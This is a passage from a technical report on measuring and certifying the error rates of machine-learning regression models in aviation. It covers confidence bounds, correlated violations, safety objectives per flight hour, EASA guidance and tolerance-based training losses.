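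Neither method accounts for differences between the test data and real operation. If the test flights all took place in summer, adding more summer flights would shrink ε but would not measure the violation rate in winter.

### Successive predictions from one flight

In both calculations, n is the number of independent observations, and a flight recording contains far fewer of them than predictions. If the runway network makes a prediction at every new sample, five times a second, successive input windows share 59 of their 60 samples, so their errors are nearly the same. Dalla Corte lists this correlation as a source of uncertainty and asks for it to be analyzed, but does not say how to adjust n.

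A gust or sensor fault that spoils the predictions on one approach may cause dozens of violations at once. At 140 knots, the last ten kilometres of an approach take about 140 seconds and produce roughly 700 predictions. Seventy-one approaches would supply the 49,500 predictions that a 1-point margin seems to need, but they contain few such events.

A standard approximation for grouped data shows how much this can matter. With m predictions per approach and a correlation ρ between the violations within an approach, n predictions are worth about

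n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a developer has 100 approaches of 700 predictions each, and ρ is 0.1. The 70,000 predictions are worth only about 990 independent ones. Hoeffding's margin is then 7.1 points instead of the 0.8 that the developer would calculate from 70,000, and the network cannot pass.

A simpler method treats each approach as one observation. The developer calculates the violation rate on every approach and averages these rates. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it applies to these rates, with n equal to the number of approaches. The exact binomial test does not apply to them, because it requires each observation to be either a violation or not. To use it, the developer can pick one prediction at random from each approach. With either method, approaches flown by the same pilot on the same day may not be independent.

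Overlapping windows also make the measured violation rate too low if developers assign them to training and test sets at random, because most test windows then have near-copies in the training set. In *Uncertainty-Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material-Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory*, Afifi, Khabou and colleagues (2026) used data from a test bench for angle grinders, divided into two-second windows that start a quarter of a second apart. They avoided this problem by assigning whole recordings to training, validation or testing.

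In *Statistical Methods for Critical Scenarios in Aeronautics*, Alrachid, Ehrlacher and colleagues (2014) also held back whole landings when testing models of an aircraft's deceleration. But to make one model easier to fit, they assumed that values at different moments of a landing were uncorrelated, which they acknowledged is generally untrue. Holding back whole recordings keeps the test fair, but it does not make the predictions within each recording independent.

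### Violation rates in separate operating regions

Dalla Corte illustrates the regional limit with a model that takes images as input. He divides a validation set into six regions by light and visibility. Some of his rates do not correspond to whole numbers of violations. For example, 4.8 per cent of 96 samples would be 4.6 violations. The table below therefore adds the nearest whole count and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that count.

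| Region | Samples | Rate in the thesis | Nearest count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, over 5 km | 3,333 | 0.3% | 10 | 0.1–0.6% |
| Night, over 5 km | 2,500 | 0.8% | 20 | 0.5–1.2% |
| Dusk, 1–5 km | 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 | 0.8–2.3% |
| Night, 1–5 km | 200 | 2.5% | 5 | 0.8–5.7% |
| Dusk, under 1 km | 155 | 3.1% | 5 | 1.1–7.4% |
| Night, under 1 km | 96 | 4.8% | 5 | 1.7–11.7% |

The overall violation rate is about 0.8 per cent, far below the 5 per cent limit for a Major failure. The rate is six times as high on nights with visibility under one kilometre, but only 1.3 per cent of the samples come from those nights, so they barely affect the overall rate.

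Dalla Corte labels the last two regions critical, and both measured rates are below the 7.5 per cent limit. But the last region had 5 violations in 96 samples, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.7 per cent. This is not enough data to establish that the region meets its limit. At the stricter δ of 0.0001, which he requires for the overall rate, the upper bound would be about 19 per cent. The developer would need about 400 independent samples, with a similar measured rate, to bring the upper end of the 95 per cent interval below 7.5 per cent.

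The proposal deliberately omits the margin ε for regions. Dalla Corte regards the regional limit as a way to find weak spots, not as a guarantee. He also worries that adding samples to rare regions would make the dataset less representative.

Developers can avoid that problem by weighting each region's rate by how often the region occurs in operation. Suppose they collect ten times as many samples from nights with poor visibility and find the same 4.8 per cent rate. Pooling all the samples would raise the overall rate from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. If they keep the region's weight at its operational share of 1.3 per cent, the overall rate stays at 0.8 per cent, and the estimate of the regional rate becomes much more precise. The US rules for glucose monitors already require a confidence bound in every band of readings.

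If a critical region exceeds its limit, Dalla Corte lets the developer either remove the region from the operational design domain (ODD) or return to training.

### Choosing the regions before the test

How developers draw the regions can determine whether a model passes. If the example had a single region for all nights, its violation rate would be about 1.1 per cent, which would hide the poor results in low visibility. A developer who has seen the errors could choose the boundaries that make the model look best.

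Searching for bad regions after the test can turn up regions that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 2 per cent everywhere, and someone divides the test data into 100 regions of 50 samples each. By chance alone, about two of the regions will have at least four violations, a rate of 8 per cent or more.

Dalla Corte therefore requires developers to define the regions before they select a model, starting from the explicit parameters of the ODD where possible. They must also fix the rule that makes a region critical. Developers may explore the regions during development, but after choosing the model they must freeze and document the regions, then check the limits on the test set.

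He offers two rules for identifying critical regions. The first selects regions whose violation rate is at or above the 80th percentile of all regional rates, and the second selects regions with less than 5 per cent coverage. If coverage means a region's share of the samples, the second rule would also make nights with visibility of 1–5 kilometres critical in the example. The second rule is more stable, because violation rates are uncertain where data are scarce. The three worst regions have about five violations each, so one or two more or fewer could change their order.

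Any region still averages over the inputs inside it. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, instead define a probability for each input x:

P(|Y − f̂(x)| > τ given x),

where Y is the true value, which may vary between occasions with the same input. The average of this probability over all inputs is the overall violation rate. They call the model unreliable at inputs where the probability exceeds a chosen level.

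Violation rates for individual inputs give the most detail possible, but nobody can measure them by counting, because a test set rarely contains the same input twice. Altieri and colleagues have to estimate the distribution of errors with another model, which can also be wrong. Violation rates for regions of inputs are less detailed, but a reader can check the counts used to calculate them.

### Where a runway-centreline network errs

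Developers need to know which conditions matter before they can draw useful regions. Two NASA studies looked for such conditions in a system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing supplies images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. All the tests ran in a flight simulator.

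*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compares the estimated and true distances for two trained networks. The first was accurate overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was left of the centreline. The second was more accurate there but had large errors when the aircraft was farther to the right. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller could tolerate these errors.

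*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, examined how light affected the success rate. A run was successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline throughout. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 am. In clear weather, the success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm, lower in the darker early morning, and very low in the afternoon, when the wing cast a shadow on the runway.

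A region defined as "daylight, good visibility" would have combined the best and worst hours in one rate. He and Schumann used the result to restrict the system to between 9 am and 2.30 pm. They report that performance drops after 2 pm, so this rule still seems to allow half an hour of poor performance.

He and colleagues also simulated dirt or an insect on the camera lens by covering part of the image with a black square ten pixels wide. The square made little difference in most positions, but it caused large deviations from the centreline when it was near the horizon or the front wheel. He and Schumann found that, of the two networks, the one with better overall performance was more sensitive to dirt, so the better choice depends on how clean the lens is.

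He et al. varied brightness and contrast together and found a curved boundary between good and poor performance. An ODD that sets a separate range for each variable forms a rectangle, so it must exclude some safe combinations or include some unsafe ones.

These results show where the system fails, but they don't measure the exceedance rate, because they describe whole runs instead of single images. A run can also fail for unrelated reasons. In one failure on a map of the runs, the aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved.

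A full run takes about three minutes, so NASA's software picks the next conditions that are likely to be most informative, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds the boundary with few runs, but the chosen conditions are not representative, so the share of them that fail would be a biased estimate of the failure rate in service. Developers can use such a search to draw the regions and then measure the failure rate in each region on fresh, representative data.

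### How large the violations are

Model B from the discussion of mean absolute error (MAE) is wrong by 10 metres on 2 per cent of inputs. With a tolerance of 2 metres, it has the same violation rate as a model that is wrong by 2.1 metres on those inputs, even though a pilot might never notice the second model's violations. A report should therefore also state how large the violations are, and three measures describe this.

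The maximum error is the easiest to understand, but it comes from a single input, so one faulty record can determine it. It also tends to grow with the size of the test set. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with an MAE of 0.4 metres, the largest of 1,000 errors is about 3 metres on average, and the largest of 100,000 is nearly 5. Comparing the maximum errors of two models is fair only if the test sets are similar in size.

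A high quantile is less sensitive to single records. The 99th percentile of the absolute error is the value that 1 per cent of errors exceed. The violation rate is at most 1 per cent exactly when this percentile is within the tolerance. Unlike the rate, the percentile is in units such as metres or degrees, so it also shows how close the model is to its limit. Estimating an extreme quantile takes many samples. A developer needs 2,995 independent samples to be 95 per cent confident that the largest error in a test set is above the true 99.9th percentile.

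The mean excess is the average amount by which violations exceed the tolerance:

mean excess = (sum of |e| − τ over all violations) / (number of violations).

Violations exceed the tolerance by 8 metres for model B and by 0.1 metres for the model with errors of 2.1 metres. This measure can be misleading when there are few violations, so a report should give their number beside it. If the tolerance varies with the input, developers can divide each error by its own tolerance and apply all three measures to the results.

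### The curve of violation rate against tolerance

Experts may disagree about the tolerance or revise it later, so a developer can calculate the violation rate at many tolerances and plot the results as a curve. The curve starts near 100 per cent at a tolerance of zero and falls to zero when the tolerance reaches the largest error. Many authors plot the share of errors within the tolerance instead and call the result a regression error characteristic curve.

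Most of the other measures can be calculated from the curve. The 99th percentile is the tolerance at which the curve falls to 1 per cent. The area under the curve to the right of τ equals the violation rate times the mean excess, and the area under the whole curve is the MAE. For model B, the curve is at 100 per cent up to 0.1 metres and at 2 per cent from there to 10 metres, so the area is 0.1 + 0.02 × 9.9, or about 0.30 metres. Curves with the same total area can have different heights at τ, so the MAE does not determine the violation rate.

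In an early example of such an analysis, Alrachid and colleagues predicted an aircraft's deceleration during landing, so that large differences from the measured values could indicate worn brakes. They trained five kinds of model on 1,505 recorded landings and counted how many test landings fell into each band of relative error, from 0–1 per cent up to 99–100 per cent. These counts form a histogram, and their running total gives a curve showing how many landings fall within each error limit. The model with the best average error also had the most landings in the low bands.

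Each landing contributes a single relative error, calculated from the first 40 seconds as a whole, so a short but large error within a landing can still go undetected. The study calls its summary figure a median percentage error, but the formula calculates a mean, which shows why a report should include the formula for each measure.

Afifi and colleagues used the same approach to predict nine quantities for used angle grinders, including temperatures, motor current and speed. Their tolerance-based accuracy is the share of predictions within a given percentage of the true value, so it equals one minus the violation rate for a relative tolerance. At a tolerance of 2 per cent, the average accuracy over the nine outputs was 96.5 per cent. Accuracy for the speed under load was much lower and varied between the three types of network they tried.

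| Network | R² for speed | MAE, revolutions per minute | Violation rate at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.9924 | 61.4 | 13.3% |
| GRU | 0.9875 | 79.0 | 20.1% |
| xLSTM | 0.9887 | 86.4 | 24.8% |

The coefficient of determination, R², is above 0.98 for all three networks, yet at least one prediction in eight violates the tolerance. The xLSTM also has a higher R² than the GRU, but more violations. The MAE gives the same ranking as the violation rate here. R² can also be low when the errors are small. For the play in one bearing, every LSTM prediction was within 2 per cent, but R² was only 0.34 because the true value hardly varied in the test data.

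Afifi and colleagues also summarise each curve by its area. For the LSTM, the areas for speed and motor current are both 0.48, although the violation rates at a 2 per cent tolerance are 13.3 and 8.3 per cent respectively. An area combines many tolerances, including some that nobody intends to apply, so it cannot replace the rate at the required tolerance. Afifi and colleagues use the 2 per cent tolerance only to compare models and do not present it as a limit for safe use.

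### A specimen report

The specimen below describes an invented network that uses camera images to estimate a helicopter's sideways distance from the runway centreline. The sample sizes and whole counts come from the six-region example, and the other values are made up.

Besides the rate and size of violations, a report should include their direction and duration. Direction matters because errors in one direction may be more dangerous than errors in the other. Duration matters because a pilot may ignore a display that is wrong for an instant but follow one that is wrong for several seconds. The report should also describe any excluded inputs, because a developer can lower the violation rate by removing difficult images from the test.

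| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, unchanged since before the test |
| Output and error | Sideways distance in metres, estimated minus true |
| Tolerance | ±2 metres, constant, from the system's safety margin, fixed before the test |
| Severity of a misleading output | Major |
| Operating conditions | Day, dusk and night, dry runway, no snow |
| Reference values | Exact positions from the simulator |
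| Test data | One image from each of 7,284 simulated approaches, none used in training or model selection |
| Independent observations | 7,284, with conditions drawn separately for each approach |
| Excluded inputs | 12 images with a failed camera, not counted in the 7,284 |
| Overall violation rate | 59 of 7,284, or 0.81% |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.3%, exact one-sided binomial bound with δ = 0.0001 |
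| Overall limit | 5%, met |
| Regions | Six, by light and visibility, fixed before model selection |
| Dusk, visibility under 1 km | 5 of 155, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1–7.4%; limit 7.5%, met |
| Night, visibility under 1 km | 5 of 96, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.7–11.7%; limit 7.5%, not demonstrated |
| Direction of violations | 38 too far left, 21 too far right |
| Maximum error | 6.8 metres |
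| 99th and 99.9th percentiles | 1.9 and 4.3 metres |
| Mean excess | 0.9 metres, over 59 violations |
| Violation rate at other tolerances | 6.4% at 1 metre, 0.25% at 3 metres, 0.12% at 4 metres |
| Longest continuous violation | 1.4 seconds, in 200 complete approaches at five images a second |
| Average errors | MAE 0.37 metres, root mean squared error 0.56 metres |
| Known gaps | No real camera images, no dirt on the lens |
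| Decision | No use at night with visibility under 1 km until about 300 more approaches in those conditions have been tested |

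## From a violation rate to a failure probability in flight

A violation rate is a probability per input, but most aviation safety objectives are probabilities per flight hour. If the runway network makes five predictions a second, it makes N = 18,000 in an hour, and each can be a violation.

Misleading runway guidance is a Major failure, so its probability must be below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose that a single violation is enough to cause the failure and that violations are independent. With a violation rate p, the probability of at least one in an hour is

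F = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is very small, this is close to N·p. Meeting the objective therefore requires a rate of about 10⁻⁵/18,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is one violation in 1.8 billion predictions. At a rate of 5 per cent, the network would produce 900 violations an hour on average, and a failure would be almost certain.

Dalla Corte's limit of 5 per cent for Major failures is about 90 million times the rate that this calculation permits. He expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to make up the difference. If every uncaught violation caused a failure, these measures would have to catch all but one in 90 million, which is far beyond what a pilot's cross-check can achieve.

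Cima and colleagues also doubt that a monitor can compensate for a weak model. Recognising a wrong output can be as hard as producing a right one, so the monitor may need to be as complex as the model. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures and would not make the guidance available when the pilot needs it.

The number of predictions per flight hour also depends on how long the system is in use. The runway network runs only during the approach and makes about 700 predictions over the last ten kilometres. On a one-hour flight with one approach, the permitted rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 26 times the rate for continuous use. The calculations below assume a full hour of use, with 18,000 predictions, as Dalla Corte's formulas do.

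### Three rules for what causes a failure

A correction vector that is wrong for a fifth of a second may not affect the pilot. Dalla Corte therefore gives three formulas for the probability of failure, which cover failures caused by a single violation, by k violations in a row, or by at least m violations within a time window. He suggests them for future work and leaves them out of his proposed requirements. The formulas assume that violations are independent, and engineers must judge which one fits the system.

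For k violations in a row, his formula is

F = (N/k)·pᵏ.

If the guidance has to be wrong for a full second, k is 5. With p = 5 per cent, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour.

This is too low, because the formula in effect divides the hour into 3,600 separate blocks of five predictions and counts only the runs that fill a block. It misses a run that starts in the middle of one block and ends in the next. A run can start at any prediction that follows a correct one, so a better approximation is

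F ≈ N·(1 − p)·pᵏ,

which gives 5.3 × 10⁻³, nearly five times as much. The difference can change a design decision. By the original formula, a 5 per cent violation rate meets the Major objective if a failure takes seven violations in a row. By the corrected one, it would have to take eight.

For the window rule, let P be the probability that a window of n predictions contains at least m violations. The binomial distribution gives P, and the formula for the failure probability is then

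F = 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ ≈ N·P.

Suppose a failure occurs when at least five of the ten predictions made in two seconds are violations. At p = 5 per cent, P is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and F is 0.68. The shortcut N·P works only when the result is small, and here it gives 1.15, which is not a possible probability. The full formula also overestimates F, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten predictions and the formula counts the same cluster of violations several times. Counting each cluster once gives about 0.4.

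| What causes a failure | Probability per hour at p = 5% | Highest p that meets 10⁻⁵ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One violation | almost 1 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Five violations in a row | 0.0053 | 1.4% |
| Five violations within ten predictions | about 0.4 | 0.5% |

The table uses the corrected counts and still assumes independence. If a failure requires five violations in a row, the monitors and the pilot would have to catch all but about one failure in 530, which is far more plausible than one in 90 million. But the safety argument now depends heavily on the choice of rule, so that choice needs its own evidence. Engineers could show pilots wrong guidance for different lengths of time in a simulator and record when they start to follow it.

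Dalla Corte adds the generalisation margin after converting to flight hours. It is safer to add it to the violation rate p before converting, because the conversion magnifies small differences. If the network violates the tolerance on 4 per cent of test inputs and the margin is 1 percentage point, the failure probability for five violations in a row is 0.0018 without the margin and 0.0053 with it.

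### Why violations come in runs

The assumption of independence is wrong for the runway network, whose successive input windows overlap almost completely. If one prediction violates the tolerance, the next probably will too.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated glitches from persistent errors. In an isolated glitch, changing a single pixel of the image might be enough to correct the output, and an error on the next image is no more likely than usual. Errors persist from one image to the next when the model is working in conditions where it had little training data or where the task is harder, and they form "sequences of heightened errors". A gust that the runway network cannot measure would cause such a sequence for several seconds.

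Suppose the overall violation rate p stays at 5 per cent, but each violation is immediately followed by another with probability c. The expected number of runs of at least five violations in an hour of N predictions is then N·p·(1 − c)·c⁴.

| Probability c that the next prediction is also a violation | Average length of a run | Separate runs per hour | Runs of five or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
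| 5% (independent) | 1.05 predictions | 855 | 0.0053 |
| 50% | 2 predictions | 450 | 28 |
| 90% | 10 predictions | 90 | 59 |

All three networks have a violation rate of 1.4 per cent. If violations are independent, the guidance is wrong for a full second about once in 190 hours. In the network with c at 90 per cent, this happens about once a minute. To meet the Major objective, that network would need a violation rate of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹.

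Runs have the opposite effect under the single-violation rule. They group the same number of violations into fewer separate events, so the permitted violation rate rises from 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ when the average run lasts ten predictions. Assuming that violations are independent therefore overestimates the risk if one violation causes a failure, but dangerously underestimates it if a failure takes several in a row.

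Smoothing the outputs does not necessarily help. A Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements into one estimate, normally relies on errors that average zero and are uncorrelated over time. It can remove much of the effect of a single bad prediction, but a run of errors in the same direction looks like real movement.

Errors also repeat from one flight to the next. The runway network's inputs include latitude and longitude, so it could fail at one small airfield and work everywhere else. If one flight in 100,000 lands there, the average failure probability is 10⁻⁵ per flight, but crews based at that airfield get wrong guidance every time they land there. If a crew breaks off an approach and tries again, the network gets almost the same inputs, so it will probably fail again.

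Several networks that vote on an output can share errors too. Dalla Corte calculates their failure probability as a group by assuming that they are independent. If three networks each violate the tolerance on 5 per cent of inputs, then under that assumption at least two violate it on the same input only 0.7 per cent of the time. He warns that this is optimistic if the networks are highly correlated. Three networks trained on the same recordings, all without wind data, would probably fail in the same gust, and in the worst case the group would still fail on 5 per cent of inputs.

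Developers can avoid modelling the correlation by testing the network on complete approaches. They choose a failure rule and count the approaches with a failure, so the count already includes the effect of runs of violations. However, showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one approach in 100,000 fails requires about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure.

### From a safety objective to a single image

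Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a network's allowable error rate per input from the safety objective. His example is a system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign themselves, so a missing warning is only a Minor failure.

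The calculation begins with the objective for a Minor failure, 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment divided the permitted probability among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to a system failure. It assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He calls this an objective per flight or per taxi operation, but after the halving it is in effect a limit per sign.

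The next step is to define a failure in terms of images. The system must recognise a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system collects 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

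If the network misses the sign in each image with probability q, and the misses are independent, the probability of a failure is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, j)·qʲ·(1 − q)¹²⁻ʲ, summed from j = 7 to 12,

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 12 images. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted probability.

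Under the confirmation rule, an objective of one failure in 5,000 signs permits a miss rate of one image in ten. The permitted rate q could be about 0.17 if five detections were enough, but only about 0.08 if confirmation took seven. A lower threshold would also let more false detections through. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic without them. The earlier assessment used a different distribution and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with five detections. By the binomial formula, a system with that miss probability would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the limit.

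Finally, Pai calculates how many independent test images the developer needs. He takes half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as the margin for unseen images, accepts a probability of 0.001 that the test is misleading, and gets 26,393 images from Hoeffding's inequality.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images from a moving aircraft are not independent. He argues that the requirements are still valid because random misses fall between the cases of a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. He uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic, correlated images.

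That verification is essential because a network can meet the limit for single images and still fail the objective for signs. Suppose that 10 per cent of signs are dirty, and that the network misses a dirty sign in all 12 images but never misses a clean one. It then misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, which the limit for single images allows, but it also misses 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for signs. The test on 26,393 images could not reveal this problem if each image showed a different sign. A developer would have to test complete encounters. About 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would support the limit for signs with 95 per cent confidence.

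### What carries over to regression

Pai leaves regression to future work, but part of his method applies to it directly. Given a rule for how many violations cause a failure, a developer can treat each violation as a wrong answer and derive a limit on the violation rate from a safety objective, as Pai does for missed images.

The confirmation rule is harder to transfer to regression. In sign detection, six correct images are enough regardless of the network's output on the other six, so the software only has to count. Software that receives 12 distance estimates cannot identify which are violations. If it averages them, one error more than 12 times the tolerance can push the average outside the tolerance even when the other 11 estimates are exact.

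The median is a closer equivalent. If all 12 estimates refer to the same quantity and have the same constant tolerance, the median stays within tolerance as long as no more than five are violations. Pai's formula then applies with six violations counted as a failure instead of seven, so the permitted violation rate for the same objective would be about 8 per cent if violations were independent. But the runway network predicts a different position each time, so software would first have to correct the predictions for the helicopter's movement between them.

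A steady error of 90 per cent of the tolerance may gradually lead a helicopter off course without a single violation, whereas in sign detection an image without a miss does no harm. The braking system's task for each sign is also short and has a clear end, but a regression model often runs continuously, so engineers have to decide from the aircraft's behaviour how long the time window should be and when one failure ends and another begins.

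### What EASA asks for

EASA covers the link between a model's performance and aircraft safety in objective SA-01 of its 2024 concept paper, which Dalla Corte reproduces. EASA asks the applicant, normally the manufacturer, to carry out a safety assessment that addresses the particular features of machine learning, and lists ways it expects applicants to comply.

- Where the assessment has to be quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how probable each failure mode is.
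- The applicant should add a margin for the difference between performance on known data and performance in operation. EASA suggests measuring errors in a way that reflects the hazard, and notes that the resulting figures are averages.
- If the design relies on independent components, the applicant should verify that independence, for example by checking that their errors are uncorrelated.

A violation rate fits the first two points better than mean absolute error does, but it is still an average, so the problem of runs remains.

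EASA also outlines a process in which the applicant converts the metrics and their margins into a failure probability, then analyses how later processing changes that probability. EASA expects this processing to usually improve performance, though the improvement may be small when errors are correlated. The applicant then studies the inputs with large errors, finds the parts of the operational design domain where they cluster, and limits the system's use or changes its design. If the margin for unseen data is too large, the applicant can constrain the training further or revise the system's architecture.

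The steps do not include a formula for converting a rate per input into a rate per flight hour. Pai similarly criticizes the guidance for not explaining how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety objective.

Two further objectives apply once the system is in service. The manufacturer has to identify which data to record and define metrics, target values and evaluation periods in advance. EASA anticipates that manufacturers will repeat the original safety analysis with in-service data. For the runway network, these recordings would show how long violations last in practice, which a test on isolated inputs cannot show.

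### The state of the rules in late 2026

None of this is binding yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published on 10 September 2026, describes EASA's AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

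According to AVweb, the June 2026 issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may not be present during the operation, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The objectives described above come from the 2024 issue and may change.

Two industry committees, EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe and SAE's G-34 in the United States, are preparing a separate standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their members include aviation regulators. Pai wrote in 2025 that parts of his work had informed the committees' discussions, but that the committees' work was unfinished and unpublished.

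The numerical target is also unsettled. Dalla Corte doubts that objectives written for random hardware failures suit learned components, and suggests that regulators may need new ones.

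## Training against a tolerance and falling back at run time

Developers can't train a network to minimise the violation rate directly, because training changes the weights according to the slope of the loss, and the violation rate is flat almost everywhere. With a tolerance of 2 metres, reducing an error from 10 metres to 9.9 leaves the rate unchanged. The rate changes only when an error crosses the tolerance, where it jumps and its slope is undefined. Developers who want fewer violations therefore train with a substitute loss.

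### Losses built around the tolerance

The ε-insensitive loss ignores errors within the tolerance and counts only the excess:

L = max(0, |e(x)| − τ(x)).

The average ε-insensitive loss over the data is the violation rate times the mean amount by which violations exceed the tolerance. Suppose again that one sensor reading corresponds to a distance of 20 metres 90 per cent of the time and 23 metres otherwise, with a tolerance of 2 metres. Average absolute error is lowest at an output of 20 metres, but the ε-insensitive loss is zero for any output from 21 to 22 metres, which is within tolerance of both distances. The loss is the same at 21.5 metres as at 22, although an output even slightly above 22 would violate the tolerance when the distance is 20 metres. Developers can keep a margin by training with a smaller tolerance than the specification permits.

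Some developers square the excess so that large violations count more. *HardNet++* (2026) uses such a penalty for limits on a network's outputs, and limits that the output satisfies add nothing to it. Squaring can lead to more violations when no single output is within tolerance in every case. If the rarer distance is 30 metres instead of 23, the plain loss is lowest at 22 metres, which violates the tolerance in 10 per cent of cases, while the squared loss is lowest at 22.6 metres, which violates it in all of them.

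If the tolerance varies with the input, developers can weight each error by 1/τ(x):

L = |e(x)| / τ(x).

With the illustrative runway tolerance, an error then counts ten times as much at the threshold as it does ten kilometres out. Of the two networks compared earlier, the one without violations now scores better (0.67 against 0.92), although its mean absolute error (MAE) is higher. The best output for any single input is still the median, because the weight multiplies all possible errors at that input equally. The weights matter only when the network cannot fit every input well.

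Weights that are themselves learned can have the opposite effect. Beccatini, Maltoni and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes*, trained networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics, with the loss

L = e(x)² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x).

The network outputs σ(x) along with its prediction. A larger σ reduces the penalty for a large error, and the logarithm in the loss stops σ from growing without limit. Training thus puts less weight on inputs that are hard to learn. Beccatini and colleagues want this because it improves overall accuracy, but in a safety-critical system the hard inputs may be the dangerous ones.

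A third option is to minimise the MAE subject to a limit α on the share of violations. The count in this constraint is still flat, so developers replace it with a smooth curve:

(1/n) Σ S((|eᵢ| − τᵢ)/s) ≤ α, where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

During training, the software adds a penalty when the share of inputs whose error exceeds their tolerance is above α, and it increases the penalty for as long as the share stays too high. To give this share a usable gradient, each violation is counted with a sigmoid of width s, which is hard to choose. With a tolerance of 2 metres and s = 0.5, the sigmoid's slope at an error of 10 metres is about two million times smaller than at the tolerance, so training hardly corrects the worst errors. A larger s restores the slope but counts errors well within the tolerance as partial violations.

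An asymmetric loss suits one-sided tolerances. It multiplies underestimates by a and overestimates by b:

L = a·max(0, f(x) − f̂(x)) + b·max(0, f̂(x) − f(x)).

If the loss weights underestimates by a and overestimates by b, the best output is the a/(a + b) quantile of the true value. When underestimates are weighted 99 times as heavily as overestimates, this is the 99th percentile.

### A braking distance that must not be too short

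The weights a and b matter less when each input has only one true value, because every percentile is then the same number. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes such a case, an Airbus network that replaces a physics model that takes too much memory and computing time to run on board. The network is safe only if it never gives a shorter braking distance than the physics model.

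Airbus used 544,000 calculated distances for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. A network trained on squared error underestimated the distance in 55 per cent of test cases. Training with an asymmetric squared loss lowered this only to 53 per cent.

The remedy is to add a constant to every output after training. The engineers find the largest underestimate in the calibration set and shift all predictions up by that amount. This removes nearly all underestimates, but a single bad case determines the cost for every input. The third loss in the talk anticipates this step by including an estimate t of the coming shift:

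L = average of (f̂(x) + t − f(x))².

Training then also tries to reduce the largest underestimate, because a smaller one means a smaller shift.

| Training loss | Mean squared error before the shift | Mean squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.3 | 142 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 5.7 | 112 |
| Squared error with the shift included | not given | 94 |

The slide gives 112 and 142 the same label, but 142 most likely belongs to ordinary squared error. In that case, the shift raised the root mean squared error about fivefold, from 2.3 to 11.9. Anticipating the shift reduced it to 9.7, still four times the original. Such overestimates could cause needless warnings that the aircraft will overrun the runway.

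After the shift, the network underestimated at most one of the 181,000 test distances. Ducoffe also gives a statistical guarantee that the probability of an underestimate is at most 0.04 per cent, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the calibration data are misleading. The guarantee uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how rare the errors are. Hoeffding's inequality would give a weaker bound of about 0.8 per cent with the same data. The guarantee holds for all shifts at once, so the engineers may choose the shift after seeing the calibration errors.

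The probability refers to a particular distribution of inputs. If one combination of weight and runway condition makes up 0.04 per cent of the calibration inputs, the network could underestimate every distance for that combination and still meet the guarantee. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) aim instead for a network that provably overestimates on every input.

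### Repairing a trained network

If a trained network violates its specification on known inputs, developers can try to change a few of its weights instead of retraining it from scratch. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) defines repair as minimising a performance measure, such as the training loss, subject to the specification holding for every input. A change that corrects the network's output for one input can cause a violation on another.

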